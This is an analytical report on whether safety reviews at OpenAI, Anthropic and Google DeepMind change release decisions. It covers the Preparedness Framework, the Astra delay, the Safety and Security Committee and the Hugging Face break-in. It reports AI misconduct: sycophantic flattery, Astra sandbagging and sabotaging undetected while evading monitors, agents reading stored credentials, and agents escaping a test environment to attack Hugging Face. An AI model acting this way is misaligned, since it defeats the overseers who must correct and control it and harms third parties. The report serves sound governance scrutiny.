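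A company can also stage the features that are harder to fake. For example, it could announce a release date it never expected to meet and then present the delay as caution. But reviewers who can publish freely may embarrass the company whatever it intended, and a company that repeatedly gives up valuable releases to appear safe is behaving much like a careful one. The features that are easier to fake will probably become less informative first, so their weights need regular revision. An outsider should also prefer evidence the company didn't choose to publish, such as court records, to anything in an announcement.

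### Three possible verdicts

A review is mostly substantive if it covered the important question and good evidence beyond the company's own announcement shows that it changed a significant decision or practice. A review that changed nothing can also qualify, but only if the reviewers had deep access and the power to delay or stop the decision, and someone outside management can confirm that they tested the company's claims and found nothing that required a change.

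A lack of information isn't enough to call a review mostly symbolic. That verdict also requires documented evidence that the review reported after the decision it was supposed to inform, that its terms excluded the main question, or that the company advertised the review and then ignored its findings without giving a good reason. There must also be no good evidence that the review changed anything important in some other way.

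All other reviews are classed as "cannot tell." This verdict will be common because companies publish so little about their reviews, and it does not imply that a review is symbolic. After scoring the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues concluded that future commitments need mechanisms for public verification. Such mechanisms would make it possible to classify some of these reviews as real or symbolic.

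Counting the features is not enough to judge a review, since six that are easy to adopt can't make up for terms of reference that leave out the decision at issue. The Justice Department likewise says that its own questions are "neither a checklist nor a formula". A single review may also deserve two verdicts if it changed what the engineers do but never examined what the chief executive did.

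## Do reviews before release ever stop a release?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published rules for their release checks. At each company, specialists test the model and describe the danger, and senior managers then decide what to do about it.

### From test results to a decision

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development too. The check has five steps:

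1. Staff run automated tests. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for slower work such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.
3. If the model has crossed it, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.
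4. The group recommends a release, more tests, or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse it.

The same executive appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without the group. The group cannot "filibuster" and is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Other employees can report a suspected breach of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

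*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted when this version came out, found the new structure more sensible than the old one. But it objected that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that a safeguard works, and that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". This omission matters in step 5, where the chief executive only has to find that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

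Anthropic publishes its main review, the Risk Report, every three to six months rather than with each release. The report covers all its public models and some internal ones. Anthropic does a separate risk analysis for a release only if the new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Each new model also gets a system card, a document describing its tests and behaviour. Staff experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the company's scaling policy, approve the report and decide on any release that depends on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards.

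One important exception is that the board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Outside reviewers have less influence on timing. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments can easily arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews earlier.

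Anthropic's employees have better protection when they object. They can complain anonymously, and at least one director must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, so someone would probably notice if management published a much rosier version.

Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", which resemble OpenAI's thresholds. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff run early-warning tests. If a model reaches one of these levels, they write a safety case, which argues that the safeguards make the risk acceptable. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The Future of Life Institute's experts noted that it is unclear whether that body could resist pressure from the executives.

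### Checks that managers skipped, hurried or overruled

One of the earliest cases involves the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI set up to approve major releases. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that the test had used an early GPT-4 without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it learned of the test. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

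The test was small, and the model may have been harmless enough for it, but the board learned of the test too late to prevent it. The case also shows how a joint body can fail when one of its parent companies controls the product and can release it to users without asking.

OpenAI ran safety tests on GPT-4o before releasing it in May 2024, but employees told the Washington Post that they had to squeeze the tests into about a week to meet a launch date that management had already chosen. The company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

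Nobody has shown that the hurried tests missed a serious danger in GPT-4o. A week may have been enough for a model that was not much better at dangerous tasks than the one before. The fixed launch date is more worrying, because reviewers who find a problem on the fifth day of a seven-day test have to ask the company to cancel a public event, and they presumably know the request will be unwelcome.

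The third case is better documented because OpenAI described it itself. On 25 April 2025, the company finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, endorsed bad ideas, and could encourage angry or impulsive users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI posted in May 2025, explains how the update passed its checks. The automated tests looked good, and the small share of users given the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, so managers had to weigh the testers' vague unease against favourable results. They released the update, a decision OpenAI described as "the wrong call".

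The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's most formal check, would not have helped. The new version, published only ten days earlier, covers "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that tells a troubled user what he wants to hear can do real damage well below that level. The new version also moved the danger of AI persuasion out of the framework and left it to other company policies.

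OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, let some users try new versions early, add tests for sycophancy, and announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI kept at least part of the promise. The system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, included measurements of sycophancy, on which the new model did much better than GPT-4o. By September 2026 the company also had "blocking alignment evaluations" (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), which a model must pass before employees can use it widely as a coding agent. These evaluations mostly target rule-breaking by agents rather than flattery. It is much harder for outsiders to establish whether testers' unease now stops a launch, since they would need to know of a case in which testers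 objected despite good numbers and the company held the launch back.

In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law. The accusation and denial alone are not enough to judge the review.

### Restraint without a rule

Anthropic has held back a model it could have sold. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations to secure their own software. In June it publicly released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for research at Anthropic, said at the time that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release,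 according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

It isn't obvious that a safety review produced these decisions. Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for the automation of research. It has no threshold for hacking, and the log of changes since February 2026 doesn't show that one was removed. So the policy did not require Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview for its hacking ability. Managers presumably learned from testing how good it was at hacking, but they chose the response themselves.

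Anthropic may also have had business reasons for restricting the model. A model too dangerous to sell is good publicity for its maker, and a restricted programme brings the company closer to some very large customers. Anthropic may also have been short of computing power, but if that were the only reason, it could have raised the price or limited everyone's use. Instead, it chose first users who could use the model for defence. The danger it cited had a factual basis. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, although the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

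Testing probably changed the decision, and management probably could have decided otherwise. The testing still had some value, since customers could not buy the model for about two months. This case is weaker evidence about the next release, when managers may find the same kind of test result less persuasive.

### A rule that slowed a model down

Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. The first test of this rule was Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

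OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days and experts' assessments. It paused only the internal activities that did not meet its new security controls, such as isolated test environments and constant monitoring.

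Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many Astra tests and training jobs remained paused until staff could move them to safer systems. OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

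On 1 September OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was indeed at the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to take control of the machine when the browser opened a single file. OpenAI also announced that the safeguards were now sufficient for release. It had restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August.

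OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of testers. It also accepted that its safeguards would sometimes block innocent work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

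Some of this slowdown would have happened without the release check. The two-week pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, and OpenAI was already tightening security because of it. It is hard to say whether the break-in or the finding of 6 August caused each training run to stop, because they came within a few weeks of each other. The restrictions specific to Astra, including monitoring all its tool use, do seem to come from the 6 August finding, because OpenAI introduced them the next day and gave that finding as the reason.

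People outside OpenAI also don't know how late the release was, because the company had not announced a date. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay. This is useful evidence from outside OpenAI, though the official may only have been repeating what the company had said.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads it. The company could argue that a full halt was never required, because in August it had not yet established that Astra was at Critical, and it specified the new controls on the same day it raised the alarm. A stricter reader could reply that the framework calls for extreme caution with models that are only forecast to reach Critical, and that some development continued while staff were still building the controls. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model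 reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still planning the update.

The larger problem is that OpenAI wrote the standard for Critical in the same weeks it wanted Astra to meet it. Some of this was unavoidable, since a standard written years earlier might have fitted the model badly. But the timing gave managers the chance to write a standard they knew the model could meet, and outsiders have no earlier text to compare it with.

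OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, reported mixed results for Astra. The model broke security rules less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was better at hiding its intentions. When researchers instructed it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI stressed that it had seen this mainly when it told the model to try. The company released Astra anyway, with monitoring as one of its safeguards.

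### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic also used to have a stopping rule, and it was broader. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that has no such unilateral commitment.

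Even under the old rule, a missing safeguard did not automatically stop a model. In the May 2025 version, if a model needed stronger safeguards that Anthropic could not provide at once, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until those safeguards were ready.

Anthropic had also changed the rules when they were hard to meet. After finishing one round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter security standard, it narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. It argued, sensibly enough, that the dangers in question came mostly from large numbers of users and that few employees could steal a model. But if a company can amend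 a requirement a week before it applies, it can comply without meeting the original requirement.

By early 2026 the tests were becoming less conclusive. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and two weeks later it rewrote the policy.

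Anthropic's main reason for dropping the commitment is a collective action problem: the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models, which could leave the world less safe. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the steps it will take no matter what happens from those it recommends for the whole industry.

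Anthropic still has two commitments to delay. Both cover only a model that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The first applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model. The second applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor who has one, or soon will, can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic expects and where a binding promise would be most useful.

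Zvi objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A commenter in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had told him it was an explicit commitment, unlike vaguer promises about not advancing AI, and that he should hold the company to it. Participants also disagreed about whether Holden Karnofsky, who took part in the discussion, had been consistent on the subject. One doubted it because Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, and that title does suggest a promise.

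Readers also wondered whether the new policy still let Anthropic pause, and in April the company added that it remained free to do so in any circumstances. It would "strongly consider" a pause even where the two commitments don't apply. But any company is free to stop selling its own product, whereas the old rule imposed an obligation that a reviewer could cite when arguing with a reluctant chief executive.

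The collective action argument is strongest against a long pause by one company and much weaker against a delay of a few weeks, which OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests a leading developer can withstand. Managers can also use the argument to answer almost any objection from reviewers, because they can nearly always say that a rival would do worse. Anthropic seems to have seen this danger, which would explain why the board and the trust must approve a report that relies on the argument. That requirement is a real constraint on who decides, but the reviewers themselves can no longer point to a finding that obliges the company to stop.

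### Judging the cases

In these cases, reviewers never stopped a release that management still wanted. Test results changed management's mind about Mythos Preview and Astra, but not in April 2025. The sixth of the eight features, the power to delay or stop a release, therefore remains largely untested at all three companies.

| Case | Features that matter most | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | The test began before the joint board could review it | Mostly symbolic for this test |
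| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Tests came before the release, but after management had fixed the date | Cannot tell |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The release process had no test for sycophancy, and managers overrode the testers' unease | Mostly symbolic on sycophancy |
| Mythos Preview and Fable 5, 2026 | Anthropic gave up sales and limited what users could do, without a rule that required it | Mostly substantive, by a small margin |
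| Astra, August and September 2026 | OpenAI slowed training and added costly safeguards after its own tests | Mostly substantive on the delay; cannot tell on the final approval |

The release check should have caught the problem with the sycophantic update, but users' complaints did so instead. The verdict on that check therefore stands, even though OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained itself unusually well. OpenAI's later tests for sycophancy count in favour of its reviews after April 2025, but they don't change the fact that this one let the update through.

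The two favourable verdicts are based on the companies acting on their reviews. The cases look much weaker on how the reviewers were appointed and how independent they were, because the executives who wanted to sell the models also made the final decisions and, at OpenAI, chose the reviewers. The companies also controlled what was published. OpenAI published awkward facts about Astra, and six days after the release it amended the system card to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. The correction was fair, but it would have been more useful to customers before the launch. The most informative document would be the Safety Advisory Group's written recommendation on Astra, with a note of whether the chief executive changed anything in it.

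## Did OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee become real oversight?

At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision on a release, so only the board can overrule him. The board has given most of that job to its Safety and Security Committee. Outsiders know more about this committee than about most companies' internal safety reviews, because two attorneys general negotiated over its powers and its chair later testified about it in court.

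### A committee that included the chief executive

In mid-May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company. The team studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had started it in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike wrote on leaving that OpenAI had prioritized products over safety and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team within days of their departure.

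The board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May. OpenAI (2024) named four directors as members: board chair Bret Taylor, who led the committee, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. It also named five senior employees, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security, all of whom worked for Altman. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, where Altman also had a seat.

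The committee's first task was to evaluate and develop OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days. Its announced mandate did not cover why the Superalignment leaders had left or whether their team had received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. OpenAI said it would publish an update on the recommendations the board adopted, so it could stay silent about any the board rejected.

OpenAI may have created the committee to end a month of bad press, or because it had just begun training its next major model, which is a sensible time to review safeguards. The date alone doesn't show which reason mattered more.

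Two directors joined during the review. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command, joined in June, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that summer. OpenAI still listed Altman and the technical experts as members when Kolter joined.

### Five recommendations and what became of them

OpenAI published the results on 16 September 2024, 111 days after the committee began. Kolter became chair, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, and Altman, Taylor and the employees left. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the new committee on the safety tests of major models. The committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

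That change was the first of five recommendations, all of which OpenAI said it was adopting:

1. Independent governance. OpenAI carried this out at once, and the attorneys general later made parts of it binding.
2. Better security. OpenAI said it was pursuing tighter separation of internal information and more staff for its round-the-clock security teams, but it set no targets. In 2026 its own agents gained administrator access to internal research systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, so the separation was still inadequate in at least one important place. OpenAI was also "carefully evaluating" a centre where AI companies would share information about threats, a promise it could keep without founding one.
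3. Transparency. OpenAI promised to "look for more ways" to explain its safety work. It has kept publishing long system cards, but it has published very little about the committee. Two years later, campaigners were still asking for the board resolution that defines the committee's powers.
4. Work with outsiders. OpenAI had just reached research agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes, and outside testing is now a regular part of its releases. However, the framework it published in May 2026 to comply with the law says only that the company "may" seek outside input.
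5. One safety framework. OpenAI promised an integrated framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", which the committee would approve. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is the closest match, but it left the safeguards for the Critical level undefined, and since May 2026 OpenAI has had two frameworks.

The facts about the credentials and the missing resolution come from Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. Its September report, signed by lawyers at Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, also criticizes OpenAI for not updating the Preparedness Framework for 17 months, which left it describing the old corporate structure. The framework commits OpenAI to a review at least once a year but to an update only if one is needed, so this is neglect more than a clear breach.

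Only the first of the five recommendations was specific enough for an outsider to check, by reading a list of names. The other four would have been hard to monitor by the standard of Neil Comrie, the Australian monitor who wanted an official and a deadline for every action. For example, OpenAI could truthfully report progress on "enhancing security measures" in almost any year.

### What the attorneys general required

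OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later built a business under the nonprofit's control. In 2024 it planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and to end the nonprofit's oversight of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have objected. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and in October 2025 the attorneys general agreed not to object to the rest of the restructuring.

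The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets several rules for the committee:

- It belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and not to the company.
- The company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model is below the company's own risk thresholds.
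- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all the company's board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.
- The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same terms.

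The power to halt a model that falls below the thresholds is probably the most valuable of these, because it lets the committee object to a danger that nobody has written a test for, as with sycophancy in April 2025. The committee might not see every such danger, though, because in 2024 OpenAI promised it briefings on "major model releases", and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was an update to an existing model.

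Both states also gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware Public Media (2025) reported that OpenAI had to add two independent members to the committee itself, but neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's summary includes that requirement.

The company must provide the staff and other support that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. This rule is weaker than it looks because, in early September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board, so a dispute over staff for the committee would have had nearly the same people on both sides.

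The memorandum also doesn't require the committee to publish its decisions. The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit directors who must be available twice a year sit on a different committee, which covers mission and strategy. The attorney general received the contract that contains the approval right, but the public did not, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as "safety and security".

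The agreements make the committee harder to weaken, although Kolter has said that they largely confirm powers it already had. A board that creates a committee by resolution can weaken it with another. Now the nonprofit would have to give notice, and taking away the committee's power to halt releases would break an agreement that the nonprofit can't end alone and that a San Francisco court can enforce. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, told Delaware Public Media that she was ready to sue if necessary. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) judged the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the original plan.

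### Whether the committee has delayed a release

Days after the agreements, a reporter asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that he declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin of Encode told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" or just words on paper, and that nobody outside knew which yet.

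Kolter gave a fuller answer under oath in May 2026, when he testified in Musk v. Altman. In that lawsuit, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had asked for more information before its final review many other times, and this had also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back.

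This testimony is the best evidence that a body outside OpenAI's management has slowed its releases. It also suggests that the committee does a final review while a release can still be delayed, which neither announcement had made clear. It came out in a trial after Kolter had refused to tell a journalist, so OpenAI hadn't planned it as publicity. But OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that its nonprofit had become merely symbolic, and testimony about an active committee helped its case.

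Kolter did not name the models, and no public record identifies a release that the committee delayed or changed. The two requests could have meant delays of days or months. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee asked only for delays that management could easily accept. The real test would be a request to hold back an important model while a rival was about to release one, and nobody has described such a case.

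In September 2026 OpenAI publicly delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns among its researchers (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

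The delay was well timed for OpenAI's reputation, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and Altman had been calling for a slowdown, but it also held back a product the company wanted to sell. Beaumont credits researchers and doesn't mention any committee, so the account is evidence that OpenAI's safety staff had influence that month. The committee may have insisted on the delay, approved it, or heard about it afterwards.

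### The staff who inform the committee

Judging a model takes more than an afternoon of using it, but Kolter also runs a university department and D'Angelo is chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. The committee therefore depends on what OpenAI's leaders and safety teams tell it. In 2025 Calvin was optimistic about the committee, provided it could hire staff. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it had any staff.

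The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly to give out grants and run its operations. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyer used the late hiring against OpenAI in his closing argument. Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body that can halt the company's releases, but he was answering a question about research staff, so it shouldn't be taken as his full view of the committee.

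OpenAI also reorganized its safety teams that summer. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced his departure in July. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a report by Wired, describes a memo from the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research who also became responsible for safety, and made Jain the interim head of safety systems. He argued that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate, and that safety staff would now shape launch decisions earlier. He may be right, but the change also means that the people who look for reasons to delay a model answer to an executive who is responsible for research as well.

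A dispute then arose over the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the team had ended in late July and that separate people had become responsible for biological risks and for hacking. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

TNW repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team. After OpenAI denied this, TNW admitted that it should have asked the company for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

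The practical issue for the committee is who combines the specialists' findings. TNW's original article objected that no single team had the whole picture any more. According to OpenAI, the specialists all report to Jain, so she has the whole picture and the committee can ask her. The directors may have lost little if she briefs them directly and in full, but they have lost a good deal if her superiors in research edit the briefing first. Nothing public shows which happens.

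The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard that appeared about a year after the restructuring, counts Preparedness as the fourth safety team OpenAI had dissolved in roughly two years, after Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. It comes from campaigners who wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in May 2026 to complain about OpenAI's board. They treat Not For Private Gain as a separate group. Their list presents the Financial Times's side of the dispute as settled fact. It also places the team's end just before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, while the newspaper dates it a few weeks after the break-in.

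### Paul Christiano joins

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government's centre for testing AI models. He still holds that government post but takes no part in the centre's work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations.

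Christiano gave his reasons the same day in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He thinks AI may be able to do AI research by itself in several months to several years, which could speed up progress enormously. Developers also train agents to collect as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, but stressed that these were subjective guesses.

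He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly by taking steps such as improving safeguards, slowing development when necessary and sharing evidence about risks. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

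The *OpenAI Report Card* is more critical. The agreements required a second nonprofit-only director by late October, and OpenAI appointed one only weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over its safety. The report card calls this the bare minimum and says it looks like a public relations move. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

They are probably right about the timing. In July, OpenAI had appointed two other directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a financial company that is an OpenAI customer. Without the deadline, the Foundation might have waited longer to appoint someone independent of the company's board.

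But OpenAI could have met the deadline by appointing any respectable director who didn't sit on the company's board. It chose Christiano, who publicly puts the chance of catastrophe within three years at 15 per cent, and gave him a seat on the only committee that can stop a release. His resignation in protest would embarrass OpenAI much more than a banker's would, so the company had safer choices if it wanted only a nominal member. He still has only one vote on the committee, and his appointment is better evidence of how the committee will act than of what it did before September.

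### The committee in 2024 and 2026

The committee's ratings on the eight features are quite different for its founding and for late 2026. These ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Feature | May 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger and timing | Weak: began after the Superalignment departures, with no fixed role before a release | Fairly strong: a final review before releases, by Kolter's account |
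| 2. Appointment and removal | Weak: the board chose the members, including Altman | Moderate: the board still chooses, but the chair must come from outside the company's board |
| 3. Independence and expertise | Strong expertise, very little independence | Strong expertise, moderate independence |
| 4. Terms of reference | Weak: future safeguards, with no mention of the departures | Strong on paper: all safety and security issues, though the contract is secret |
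| 5. Access | Fairly strong: the heads of the safety teams were members | Cannot tell: the chair sees board papers, but the committee has no known staff |
| 6. Power to delay or stop | Weak: recommendations only | Strong: authority to halt, and two formal requests for delay |
| 7. Publication control | Weak: OpenAI decided what to publish | Weak: OpenAI still decides |
| 8. Follow-through | Moderate: one clear change by September, four vague ones | Moderate: delays under oath, but no models, dates or reasons |

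The rating for independence in 2026 would be higher without the members' business ties. Quora's Poe service is a major customer of OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that D'Angelo also owns shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. The rule about ignoring shareholders' interests helps, but it is harder to exclude a director's own interests.

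Access is the one feature that may have become worse. When its five employee members left in September 2024, the committee gained independence from Altman but lost the people who knew most about the models. A small permanent staff reporting to Kolter could restore much of that knowledge without bringing back Altman's subordinates, and the agreements already entitle the nonprofit to ask for such a staff.

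It is unclear whether the committee OpenAI formed in May 2024 was real oversight. It was poorly designed, because the chief executive helped review his own company. But its review led to his removal from the committee and gave the committee a new power to delay releases, changes that a purely symbolic review probably would not have produced.

As of late 2026, the committee's oversight of releases is slightly more real than symbolic. The committee has a power that a court can enforce, and its chair has sworn that it used that power. The judgment is close because two unnamed delays may have been trivial. A document giving their length and cause could change the judgment in either direction.

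The committee's oversight during development is harder to judge. Its authority covers development as well as deployment, but it is only on record as using that authority over releases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, and OpenAI has not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

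## How independent was the investigation of the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI investigated the incident itself and invited three outsiders to study the agents' behavior: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control. OpenAI and the outside team published separate reports on 26 August.

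### From the attack to the reports

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A security alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July. By 20 July the company had traced the attack to its own agents and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

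OpenAI promised a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had given no date for its report, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders that wanted the administration to open an independent investigation. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood would assess the models' behaviour and publish the terms of their work. OpenAI may have wanted their expertise or a way to answer its critics, and the timing is consistent with either motive.

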